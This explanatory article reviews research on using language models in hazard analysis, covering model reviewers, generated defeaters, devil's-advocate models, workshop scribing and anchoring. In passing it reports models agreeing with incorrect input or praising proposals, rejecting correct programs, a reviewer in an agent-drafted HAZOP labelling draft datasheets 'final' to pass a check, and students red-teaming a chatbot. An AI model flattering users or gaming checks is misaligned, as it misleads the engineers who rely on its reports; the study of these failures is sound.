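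The first case was a gardener with asbestos damage to the lining of the lungs. Participants had to name three hazardous substances that can cause such damage. Those with ChatGPT named 2.5 correctly on average, compared with 1.8 for those without it. Both groups then had to decide whether to report the case as an occupational disease, which was the correct choice. Only 7 of 22 people with ChatGPT chose to report it, compared with 14 of 19 without it. Weuthen and colleagues suspect that the first group adopted ChatGPT's definite yes-or-no answer, while the second had to reason it through themselves.

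The third case was a dental technician made ill by beryllium. Seven of 13 people who did their own research picked the right disease from the official list. Only 1 of 15 people who used ChatGPT did, because it regularly gave the answer that none of the options was correct. Even so, the ChatGPT group rated their own expertise higher at the end than at the start, while the other group's rating hardly changed.

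This study provides only limited evidence. Nearly half of the group without ChatGPT were qualified doctors, compared with 22 percent of the group with it, and that difference alone could explain some of the better decisions made without ChatGPT. Half of the participants had dropped out by the third case, and the advantage in listing substances appeared only in the first. Still, the result is consistent with the product safety ratings and with the poor grades that newer models received for rating risk in cars.

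### When everyone asks the same model

Analysts who brainstorm with a model may each list more hazards, but their lists may also become more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that people who worked with generative AI produced less varied ideas. The difference was 0.86 standard deviations, which researchers usually count as large.

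Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested which kinds of help from a model make people's ideas less varied. They asked people to write metaphors alone, with ideas from a model, or with a model that only helped explain their own metaphor. They represented each metaphor's meaning as a set of numbers and measured how close it was to the average of the others on the same topic. The model's ideas made the metaphors more alike. When the model only helped with the explanation, the metaphors themselves were about as varied as those people wrote alone. This is one argument for writing down one's own hazards before asking a model.

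Independent judges nevertheless rated individual metaphors higher when the model had supplied ideas. Similarly, an analyst working with a model could have a hazard list that looks better, without being able to see that a colleague's list is almost the same.

In the same experiment, people who had learned English as a foreign language produced more varied metaphors than native speakers when neither group used a model. When both groups received ideas from the model, Dong and Yakura no longer detected a difference, but they could not show statistically that the difference had shrunk. Safety teams bring together designers, operators and maintenance staff because these people think of different hazards. Teams may lose some of that benefit if all their members start from the same model output.

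But hazards are not metaphors. Originality has no value of its own in hazard analysis, and ten analysts who all list the closed valve are all correct. The damage comes from a hazard that all ten leave out. Suppose each of five analysts has a 20 percent chance of thinking of a rare hazard. If they think independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If all five analysts only copy from one model that also has a 20 percent chance of naming the hazard, they have an 80 percent chance of missing it. Real analysts would add some ideas of their own, so their chance of missing it would fall between 80 percent and the 33 percent for five analysts working independently. The model could also be better than any one analyst, but it would need a 67 percent chance of naming the hazard to match the five working independently.

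Researchers disagree about how much models resemble one another. A well-known 2025 paper on the "Artificial Hivemind" reported that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, put almost the same request to 15 newer models, 50 times each. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers, but the answers also contained 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, so "two clusters" is a poor description. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

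Most of the rare comparisons came from replies that offered several metaphors at once. This is a reason for analysts to ask for many hazards and read the whole list, since the first one is probably what everyone else gets too. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Better prompts made individual design ideas rarer, but the ideas from different companies' models still fell within a shared range.

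A second model can still help. When Collier, Gruss and Abrahams gave their product questions to ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, each listed some useful failures that the others did not. They recommended combining several models, but found merging the lists by hand extremely tedious. A current model could do most of the merging if someone checks that it has not dropped unusual entries as duplicates.

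A team might also try to get variety from a single model by asking it to answer in different roles, for example first as an operator and then as a maintenance fitter. Dong and Yakura tested something similar by giving three models the background of every real participant, including age, education and first language, and having them write the metaphors in that person's place. Every simulated group wrote less varied metaphors than every human group, including the people who had used the model's ideas. The best of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 75 percent of the variety of people working alone. Asking a model to play the operator takes almost no effort and may turn up a hazard or two, but it isn't a reason to leave the real operator out of the analysis.

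## Can a model check or challenge a finished analysis?

In a human-first workflow, the team finishes the analysis before giving it to the model. The model can then act as a checklist reviewer, looking for errors of form, or as a devil's advocate, challenging the substance.

Suppose a team has finished this table for the water heater:

| Unsafe control action | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The controller provides the enable signal when the water in the tank is already at 90 degrees | Automatic cut-out at 90 degrees |
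| The controller provides the enable signal for too long when the incoming water is at 60 degrees | Automatic cut-out at 90 degrees |
| The controller does not provide the enable signal | Not applicable |

A checklist reviewer should report that the team has not considered a signal at the wrong time and that the last row gives no reason for "not applicable". It should report no missing safeguards, because both dangerous rows have one.

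A devil's advocate should ask where the cut-out gets its temperature reading. If it shares a thermometer with the controller, one falsely low reading disables both, and neither row has a working safeguard.

### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can miss a real defect or raise a false alarm. Some of the best recent figures for both errors come from requirements review, in which engineers check written statements of what a system must do. This task is fairly similar to checking a hazard worksheet.

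Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Each model checked every requirement against nine criteria, such as whether it was complete and unambiguous, for 117 judgements in all, and repeated the review 100 times. Three of the researchers, two with decades of experience, had agreed on the right answers beforehand. They found a problem in about 26 percent of the 117 cases.

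In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, found 33 percent of the problems and raised a false alarm in 11 percent of the judgements where nothing was wrong. GPT-5 found the most problems, 47 percent, but its false alarm rate was 24 percent. (The abstract attributes the 47 percent to an Anthropic model, but the detailed results attribute it to GPT-5.) Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.5 found only 30 percent.

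A team that reads silence as approval would learn very little from such a review. Of the 117 judgements, about 30 involved a real problem. Claude Opus 4.7 typically found 10 of these, raised about 10 false alarms and stayed silent on the other 97. Twenty of those 97 still contained a problem:

20 / 97 ≈ 21%.

The figure was 26 percent before the review, so the lack of a warning from the model is barely evidence of anything. False alarms waste time, but people can see and dismiss them, while a miss goes unnoticed. A miss does harm when an engineer skips a check because the model raised nothing, which is an omission error. If the team treats the review only as a source of extra hints, a miss leaves it no worse off than before.

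Detection also depends on the kind of defect. Claude Opus 4.7 found about half of the problems with ambiguity and the style rules, but did far worse when a requirement misstated the need behind it. The published rates imply that there were nine such requirements and that the model never found more than one in a run. It also never found the one unnecessary requirement. Repeating the review would not catch these defects, though it would catch some that a model finds only occasionally.

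Shefa and colleagues deliberately used a plain prompt without worked examples, so a team that writes its prompt more carefully may get better results. They also tried a second set of requirements, which engineering students wrote in 20 minutes. GPT-5 found 61 percent of the problems in that set and raised very few false alarms. Model reviewers may therefore help most with poor work, where the mistakes are easy to see.

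### Rejecting correct work

In another study, models made the opposite error and rejected correct work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, and asked five models whether each program did what the task required. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26 percent of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no. This rose to 59 percent when it also had to explain its answer, and to 73 percent when it had to propose a fix as well. In return, it accepted almost no faulty programs.

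Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted in the same direction, but much less. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed when it had to explain its judgments, and a small Mistral model rejected fewer correct programs and accepted more faulty ones. Across all five models, almost half of the wrong rejections were based on a supposed logic error, and 14 percent on a requirement that was not in the task.

The two studies reached different results partly because they gave the models different tasks. The models Shefa tested worked through a long grid and could skip most of it without comment. Those Jin and Chen tested looked at one program at a time, and the request for a fix presumably made GPT-4o more likely to report a fault. A hazard team could apply both lessons by asking the model about one row at a time and requesting only a verdict and the worksheet text that supports it. The team can also test the model by putting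 ten deliberate errors into a copy of an old worksheet and counting how many the model finds.

Even a checklist can make a model's review less accurate. In a preliminary experiment for *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Liu and Gao had a DeepSeek model examine 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The model judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without help and in 11 with notes from an analysis tool. When the same notes were presented as a checklist, it got only 5 or 6 pairs right, because it declared more functions safe after reaching the end of the list. Thirty pairs are too few to settle the matter, but the result is another reason to use ordinary code for a check where possible.

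### Arguing by elimination

The devil's advocate needs something definite to argue against, such as an assurance case. Many safety engineers write these structured arguments, which start from the claim that the system is acceptably safe and work down to the evidence. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) point out in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that the people who judge such a case are prone to confirmation bias and tend to notice whatever supports the conclusion.

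Eliminative argumentation is one answer to this. The team writes its doubts, or defeaters, into the argument and gains confidence as it removes them one by one. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) explains the three types of defeater. Suppose the claim is that water never leaves the heater's tank above 90 degrees, and the evidence is 200 test runs in which the thermometer never showed more than 90.

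- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why the claim may be false: unless the switch sticks and the heater stays on.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence: but the thermometer sits in the coldest part of the tank.
- An undercutting defeater finds a gap between the evidence and the claim: unless all 200 runs used cold inlet water.

The team must then address each doubt. It could refute the last one by showing that some runs used water at 60 degrees. If it can't, it has to run more tests, change the design or openly accept the remaining doubt. Under the rules in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim counts as unsupported until the team has settled the doubts about it, and so does every claim that depends on it. A model that writes a hundred defeaters in a few minutes can therefore delay an entire safety case.

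### How many of the doubts are worth having?

Viger, Murphy and colleagues had earlier proposed using GPT-4 to challenge assurance cases, and in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2024) they tested a model on two industrial ones. One case was for a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front, and the other was for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. The model produced 171 defeaters, which are possible reasons to doubt a case's argument. The cases' developers confirmed 25 percent of them, about 43, as reasonable doubts or actual errors.

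Each defeater had to include what was wrong, where in the argument it was, and why it mattered. A good one for the collider was that a claim relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect stray beam and assumed the system would always give a timely warning. A weaker one for the cruise control was that the effectiveness of its radar and machine learning was uncertain, with no mention of which claim this would affect.

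In a later talk of the same title, Viger (2025) also reported a study in which eight practitioners used the tool on assurance cases. They added about 32 percent of the model's defeaters to their cases and found the tool especially useful as a sanity check after their own first pass. Only about 5 percent of the defeaters could not be repaired. About 30 percent of the defeaters came only from the model and 23 percent only from people, so neither could replace the other.

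Viger argues that raising doubts is a relatively safe use for a model that makes things up. If an engineer asks whether a car's automatic brake works at night, the model may answer yes and cite infrared sensors that the car doesn't have, which creates false confidence. If the model instead warns that the infrared sensors could fail, the engineer wastes a minute. The argument is sound for each doubt but weaker for the whole list, because a team that has answered 171 doubts may well feel that it has covered everything. If three quarters of the doubts aren't useful, the engineers may also start to skim before they reach the one about the thermometer.

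Sorting the good defeaters from the bad is also a matter of opinion. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, went back to the marks that two experts had given Viger's defeaters. For each one, the experts had marked the what, the where and the why from 0 to 2. Cohen's kappa compares their agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

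A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the "why" of the cruise control defeaters, the two experts agreed on 42 of 75, or 56 percent. Since both gave most defeaters the top mark, chance alone would produce 57 percent agreement, so kappa was slightly below zero. The highest of the six kappa values was 0.44, which is moderate.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on the defeaters where the experts had agreed. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both wrong and missing labels, was 0.84 out of 1. The classifier could help a team decide which defeaters to read first. But its training left out the more contentious cases, and it assesses whether a defeater is specific and relevant, not whether it is true. It could still give a high rating to a precise objection about a thermometer that the heater doesn't have.

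Gohar's group had tried generating defeaters for two systems in 2024, and the models found known doubts as well as plausible new ones. It has since turned to what happens to a doubt afterwards. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and turned them into a card with six headings. For the heater, a card might look like this:

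| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Raised by the model, confirmed by the lead analyst |
| What | The cut-out and the controller use the same thermometer |
| When | Review of the finished analysis, second version |
| Where | The safeguard in both dangerous rows |
| Why | One low reading would disable both |
| How | Give the cut-out its own sensor at the top of the tank, and review this if the tank changes |

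The card should also record why a team dismissed a doubt, so that an assessor can disagree and nobody has to argue the point again after the next design change. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet tested them with users. A team with 171 defeaters from a model needs something like the card, though it is overkill for a heater.

### Does an objection from a machine make people think?

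A good objection doesn't help if the team dismisses it, and psychologists have long known that people respond differently to a dissenter who believes the objection. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth. Each participant discussed a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, but Nemeth's team had written their arguments in advance. Two shared the participant's preference for a low award, and the third argued for a high one. Some participants learned that the third person really held this opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

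The arguments were identical, but the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of the solutions groups produced. Sincere dissent again did better than devil's advocacy, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the assigned position. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

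A model told to object looks a lot like a person assigned to object. It would object even to a perfect analysis, so the team can't learn anything just from the fact that it objects.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) hoped that a model might avoid this problem, since it has no standing in the group to lose. They asked 350 people in 120 small online groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person first made a prediction alone, then saw a separate AI program's prediction, and then discussed the case with their group. In most groups, GPT-3.5 acted as devil's advocate, arguing against either the program or the group's majority. It either posted three criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

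Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that argued against the program and kept replying raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and a p-value of 0.047 is weak evidence after four comparisons. The version that argued against the majority, which most resembles a model challenging a team's own analysis, made no significant difference. Participants also got tired of the devil's advocate when it repeated itself. But the groups with the highest accuracy rated their own performance lowest, so a safety team's complaints about a devil's advocate do not prove that it is useless.

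GPT-3.5 was a weak debater by the standards of December 2026, and the participants could not look up whether an objection was true, whereas a safety team often can. If the objection is that two devices share a thermometer, an engineer can check the wiring diagram, and the danger is the same whether or not anyone sincerely believes the objection. Nemeth's finding probably matters more for vague challenges, such as the suggestion that the team has been too optimistic. A team should therefore ask for objections that it can check. It should also allow the model to reply that it has none, because an objection is more informative when the model was free not to raise one.

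*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes combining sincere and assigned dissent. A team member with a real doubt, perhaps a junior operator, passes it to the model, which presents it to the group as its own, so the operator does not have to contradict the boss. This may help, because playing devil's advocate can damage a person's acceptance in the group, according to *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025). But the others may discount the doubt because it seems to come from a machine.

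### A reviewer that believes the worksheet

The team's conclusions can also anchor the model that is supposed to question them. Liu and Gao's main experiment shows how. They gave models functions with a real security flaw, along with notes about the code. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that the missing safety check was there and cited a line number. For repaired functions, they also wrote notes that falsely reported a missing check.

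DeepSeek's chat model found 75 percent of the flaws when given true notes and 64 percent when given false assurances (notes that a missing check is present). Liu and Gao then tested seven newer models, and false assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms (notes that a present check is missing) did not significantly lower any model's accuracy. The DeepSeek model disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances. A model will look for a check it is told is missing, but has no reason to look for one it is told is present.

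A hazard worksheet contains many assurances, such as "Automatic cut-out at 90 degrees". A model that reads this may well assume that the cut-out works and move on. We can't assume that the exact numbers from computer code apply to hazard worksheets, but the same thing could easily happen with a safeguard.

The model could usually spot false assurances when Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately. It refuted 76 percent of them, nearly the same share as for false alarms. They tried several ways of getting it to check claims this way during a review. The table shows how each changed the share of flaws that the DeepSeek model found despite false assurances.

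| Remedy | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims that still need checking | +18 at first, about +8 on new code (not significant) |
| Remove the assurances | No effect |
| Have the model give a verdict before it sees the notes | +5 |
| Check each claim in a separate request, then show the model which ones failed | +13, and +12 on new code |

Removing the team's assurances did not help here. When the notes were true, performance fell by 10 points without them, probably because the notes had helped the model find the right part of the code. Making the model commit to a verdict first helped a little, and it also made true notes more useful, which is a reason to do it despite the small gain. The separate check was the only remedy that still worked on new code, but it gave a second model, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, only a small and uncertain gain. Combining the separate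 check with an early verdict worked less well than the check alone.

If a model wrote part of the analysis, it makes sense to use a different model for the review. Jin and Chen mention research in which models acting as judges favoured answers that resembled their own. But a different model can be misled just as easily by false assurances. These seemed to have no effect on Qwen-Plus in Liu and Gao's first sample but lowered its score by 11 points in a later one.

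To run the separate check, a team can copy out every statement in its worksheet that something is safe, independent or impossible. It then gives the model one statement at a time, together with the system description, and asks which part of the description proves it. For the heater's cut-out, the model should look for a second temperature sensor. If the description doesn't mention one, somebody has to inspect the heater.

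## What changes when a whole team uses a model in a workshop?

A hazard workshop brings together people who know the equipment, such as someone who has repaired the heater and can say at once whether it has a second temperature sensor. In the 2025 Chemical Processing podcast episode *Can an AI Copilot Streamline HAZOPs?*, safety consultant Trish Kerin explains that HAZOPs take so long because so many experts have to sit down together.

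Suppose the designer of the water heater tells the team that the thermometer sits halfway up the tank. The fitter says the last replacement didn't fit there, so it went in near the bottom. Nobody updated the drawing, so an analyst working alone with the drawing and a model could not have known. The fitter's comment prompts the operator to mention that the water is sometimes too hot in the morning, which had seemed unrelated. The designer then agrees in front of everyone to move the thermometer, and will probably take that promise more seriously than a row in a spreadsheet.

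Workshops also waste some of what people know. Only one person can speak at a time, so ten people who share an hour equally get six minutes each. Someone waiting to speak may forget the point or decide the discussion has moved on, which psychologists call production blocking. A junior operator may keep quiet once a senior engineer has called a scenario impossible. Vysus Group (2025), which sells HAZOP software, adds that a study often needs ten or more experts, and that tired engineers make mistakes as they go through one node (a section of the plant) after another. Video meetings spare people the travel, but participants engage less, according to Kenexis' *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models*, a webinar announcement from another seller of HAZOP software. *AI in HAZOP*, by the consultancy Synergen OG, notes that accident investigators often criticise the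 hazard analysis.

### Four places for a model

A model can reduce some of these problems and make others worse, depending on who sees its output and when.

| Place | Who sees the output | When |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the worksheet | The chair, or the whole team | Before anyone has discussed the node |
| Transcribing and filling in | The scribe, and the team if someone reads the entries back | During the discussion or after it |
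| Answering questions live | Whoever is typing, or everyone if it is on the shared screen | In the middle of the discussion |
| Reviewing overnight | The chair, then the team | The next morning, after the team has reached its own conclusions |

*Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes software that prepares a worksheet. An engineer or an AI agent takes the equipment and safeguards from the plant's drawings and builds a simulation. The software then breaks one thing at a time in copies of the simulated plant, for example by stopping a pump, and records what happens to the pressures and temperatures. Each failure becomes a proposed row in the worksheet. The simulation gives better evidence about consequences than a model's guess, but the software works from a fixed list of failures, which doesn't include a working thermometer installed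 in the wrong place.

Equinor requires a competent team to check the rows and to record its decisions separately from the generated text, so anyone can later see what the team changed. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) takes a similar precaution with a HAZOP that AI agents drafted for an ammonia plant, covering 72 scenarios in 16 nodes. Every entry is labelled "proposed" because no HAZOP team has met. Such labels can fail, however. In the same project, a reviewer found equipment datasheets labelled "final" to get them past a check, although under the rules they were drafts.

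The chair can keep a prepared worksheet private, use it as a list of questions, and raise only those that the discussion hasn't covered.

Live answers can also make a mistake harder to challenge. Models tend to agree with incorrect input, according to slides from the European Process Safety Centre (EPSC). Suppose the senior engineer types that the thermometer would surely show an overheated tank, and the model agrees on the shared screen. To point out the mistake, the junior operator now has to contradict both the engineer and the model. The chair can reduce this risk by typing an open question instead, such as where in the tank the water could be hotter than the thermometer shows.

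Kerin prefers the team to complete the node itself and then check its work against the model's version. In the same podcast, David Jamieson, founder of the Scottish process safety firm Salus Technical, describes a related tool for a company with hundreds of ageing offshore wells. Before the experts meet, a model checks the administrators' entries and prompts for missing information, such as whether a well contains hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas. After people have assessed the risk, the model checks their assessment before it goes to management.

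An overnight review doesn't interrupt the team's discussion, but its questions may come too late for the one person who could answer them. If the fitter attends only on Monday, a question about the thermometer raised on Tuesday morning will have to wait. Models may also be less useful for finding patterns across many finished workshops. *Evaluating the Limitations of Generative AI in the Analysis of PHA Recommendations* (2025) reports that the AI had difficulty accurately identifying trends in 800 recommendations from hazard analyses and putting them in context.

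### The model as scribe

Taking notes looks like the safest job for a model, because people still do the analysis. In slides hosted by Purdue University, Kenexis describes a workflow in which software transcribes the discussion, a model condenses what people said about a consequence into 100 words or fewer, and the text goes into the right cell of the worksheet. The human scribe can then join the discussion.

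According to the slides, such tools get technical language wrong. Errors in ordinary numbers can be just as troublesome. If the designer says that the inlet water can reach sixty degrees and the software records "sixteen", the worksheet will be missing the fact behind one of the heater's two unsafe control actions. The row will still look tidy, so someone who was not in the room will have no reason to doubt it.

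A human scribe also interrupts to ask what exactly to write as the cause, and the designer and the fitter may then discover that they meant different things. Software that summarises the transcript can produce a smooth sentence without anyone having to agree on it. The team should therefore hear each finished row read aloud before leaving the node, while the people who supplied the facts are still there.

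In the same slides, the model also suggests safeguards. In the example, a control loop in a gas plant fails and opens the inlet valve of a gas-liquid separator. The row concerns pressure, but all three suggested safeguards respond to a high liquid level. The first closes the inlet valve, which could be the same valve that just failed open, and the third repeats the first. A tired team might miss these problems and count three safeguards instead of one or two.

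### Sellers' figures

Kenexis says that its method of processing a meeting transcript with a language model cut the time for a HAZOP study by over 50 percent, and that the final report was at least as good as before. This is a seller's figure from a single case study, and the announcement doesn't include the team size, the number of nodes, or a count of missed hazards, which can be easy to overlook in a well-written report.

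Vysus Group's *HAZOP Assistant* promises 35 percent less study time and says the tool identifies 70 percent of risk scenarios before the workshop. The tool mainly traces how a disturbance spreads through a functional model of the plant, so these figures are weak evidence about language models. The 70 percent is also hard to interpret. If it means 70 percent of the scenarios in the finished worksheet, it leaves out hazards that both the tool and the team missed.

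Salus Technical's experience is more informative because its founder also reports what went wrong. Jamieson explains in *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* that the company built HAZOP.AI in five days in 2023. The user typed in a node's equipment, chemicals, operating conditions and location. The model worked through small tasks, such as listing the equipment and finding the causes of similar accidents, with a separate check on the results. The tool produced a list of past incidents, questions the team was likely to raise and a partly filled worksheet.

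More than 150 companies signed up for a trial of HAZOP.AI. Their main complaint was having to type in every piece of equipment. The tool also listed hazards that didn't exist. All its examples of one kind of storage tank had an export pump, and when Salus described a tank without one, the model kept listing the pump's hazards whatever the prompt. Jamieson worried more that the model would leave out a real hazard. Salus later halted development, according to *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024).

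The host of the podcast introduced Jamieson's tool as one that cuts workshop time in half, but Jamieson described no trial that would support this. The 50 percent figure in Jamieson's article is the time programmers reportedly save with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In the podcast, Jamieson was sceptical about filling in the worksheet automatically, and compared a risk assessment to a student's dissertation, which hardly anyone reads afterwards but which the student learns from writing.

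### Nobody has counted what teams miss

No independent study published by December 2026 appears to have compared the hazards that practising teams find in workshops with and without a language model. Elhosary and colleagues examined 18 HAZOP tools, only two of which used AI, but relied on demonstrations, trial versions and talks with the sellers. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, had a model analyse a portable system for producing drinking water and asked experts to judge the result. Lee and colleagues likewise compared finished worksheets. These studies test what a model can write, but not what happens when ten people discuss it.

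Fraunhofer IKS came closer with a small manufacturing trial that considered both effort and completeness. But the institute was testing its own product, and the tool replaced a workshop. Evidence about people working together with a model has to come from outside the safety field.

### Pairs at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In 2024, the participants spent a day developing an idea for a real problem in their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chat tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, who met by video. Experts scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

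| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 381 |
| A pair | 115 | 0.24 | 412 |
| One person with GPT-4 | 155 | 0.37 | 886 |
| A pair with GPT-4 | 126 | 0.39 | 925 |

One person with GPT-4 did at least as well as a pair without it, so a company might conclude that one engineer with a model can replace a workshop. For a company that keeps the workshop, the relevant comparison is between pairs with GPT-4 and pairs without it. Pairs with GPT-4 scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The data are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations.

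Each person or pair listed five ideas, then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 percent of the time, while people with AI did so about 37 percent of the time. The people with AI had better ideas to begin with, so the ones they chose were still better on average. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have praised whatever people proposed, or that people knew ideas less well when they had not developed them alone. A HAZOP team faces a similar choice when it decides which of 70 scenarios deserve an hour of discussion. Experiments with individuals also found that models helped more with listing than with judging.

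The experiment gives a little reason to hope that AI can reduce deference between partners. Without AI, pairs tended to produce either technical or commercial proposals, presumably depending on which partner had more influence. With AI, the proposals were more evenly mixed. The measure of this split fell from 0.564 to 0.482. Analysts usually take values above about 0.555 as a sign of two separate clusters, so the split was slight even without AI.

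Among people who worked alone without AI, researchers proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff proposed more commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. The resulting balance is good for a new product but a drawback for hazard analysis, because a hazard team depends on such differences.

The experiment also could not measure completeness, because everyone had to list exactly five ideas. Completeness matters more to a hazard team, which must try not to miss any serious hazard, than to a product team, which needs one excellent idea. Two people who barely know each other also behave differently from ten colleagues of different rank. Most importantly, GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text about consumer products, but no text records where the fitter put the thermometer. The finding that one person with a model can match a pair is therefore a poor reason to cancel a workshop.

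The way people handled the AI's text probably does transfer to hazard analysis. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that in many of the proposals written with AI, more than three quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from GPT-4. If a hazard team does the same, its worksheet will double in length and contain a lot that nobody in the room said.

### Students looking for failures

Looking for failures in an AI system resembles hazard analysis more than inventing products does. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto et al., 2026) divides this work into tasks a model does alone, tasks where it proposes and a person decides, and tasks reserved for people. To test this division, Park and colleagues had 71 students each try to make a shopping chatbot give harmful or false answers. The students worked individually for 12 minutes with help and 12 minutes without, and about half had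 the help first.

Gemini 2.5 Flash helped the students by suggesting messages to send, pointing out possible failures in the chatbot's replies and drafting the reports. The students' average success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent. But they judged their own successes, and with help they did so after seeing the model's assessment, so some of the increase may come from more lenient judgement.

The model reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, but the students finally counted only 51 as successful attacks. They were much less critical of the paperwork. When the model reported a failure, they kept its category 96 percent of the time, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted that with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

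When the model acts as scribe, a team may argue hard about whether a scenario is possible and still leave a badly worded row uncorrected. Colleagues might catch more errors than a student working alone under time pressure, but each may assume that someone else has read the row.

The study also suggests that a team gains less variety from a model than a lone analyst does. With help, the average student tried 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5. As a class, however, the students had tried every kind even without help. A workshop is smaller than a class, so this is only partly reassuring. Without help, just two of the 71 students tried claiming a professional status that would justify a forbidden request. The chance that a random group of ten includes at least one of them is

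1 − (61 × 60) / (71 × 70) ≈ 26%.

With help, at least four students tried each kind of attack, which raises the chance to 46 percent or more. A real hazard team does better than a random group because the company chooses its members for their different knowledge. Ten people will still leave some gaps, and a model can fill a few of them.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four professionals who evaluate AI systems. The professionals wanted to know how each finding was produced and whether they could repeat the test after a fix. A HAZOP worksheet could show how findings were produced by marking which rows came from the model and which from the team. One of the professionals feared that a model's suggestions would "converge upon averages".

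### What disappears when the workshop gets shorter?

A faster scribe can save only the time the team spends waiting for the scribe. Suppose that in a 100-minute session, the team talks for 70 minutes and waits for 30 while someone types. If a model takes over all the typing, the session lasts 70 minutes. If the session is cut in half, to 50 minutes, the team has also lost 20 minutes of discussion.

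Kenexis may have started with a much slower scribe or included the hours spent writing the report after the meetings. In either case, the time saving could be harmless. But a team could also finish sooner because it accepted the model's wording without debate, or because a prepared row made a node look finished.

The wait while a human scribe types may have some use. It gives the fitter time to remember the replacement thermometer, and it gives a person who was waiting to speak a chance. A chair who uses a model as scribe can keep some of this benefit by pausing for a minute after each row and asking the quietest people first.

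To find out where the model saves time, a company can time a few ordinary sessions before introducing it, recording discussion and waiting separately, and then compare the minutes of discussion per node with those in sessions that use the model. If discussion time stays the same, the model has removed only the waiting, and the company can use some of the saved time on the most difficult nodes or send people home before they are tired. If discussion time falls, the company should test the shortened workshop on an old design whose serious hazards are known from later incidents, using a team that has not seen the records, and count how many of those hazards the team finds.

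## How does seeing the model's answer bias an analyst?

A worksheet row that a model has filled in can mislead an analyst in two ways. Anchoring pulls the analyst's estimate towards the model's. Automation bias leads the analyst to rely on the model instead of searching or checking. Psychologists have studied both for decades, though apparently not in safety analysts.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun the wheel in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw a 10 and 45 percent among those who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

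A model's number is usually better than a random one, so moving towards it is often sensible. This does harm when the model is wrong and the analyst corrects it only partway. Suppose a car hazard should be rated level D in a HARA, but the model grades exposure two steps too low. An analyst who raises the exposure grade by one step ends up at level C, so the hazard still gets too little protection even though the analyst disagreed with the model.

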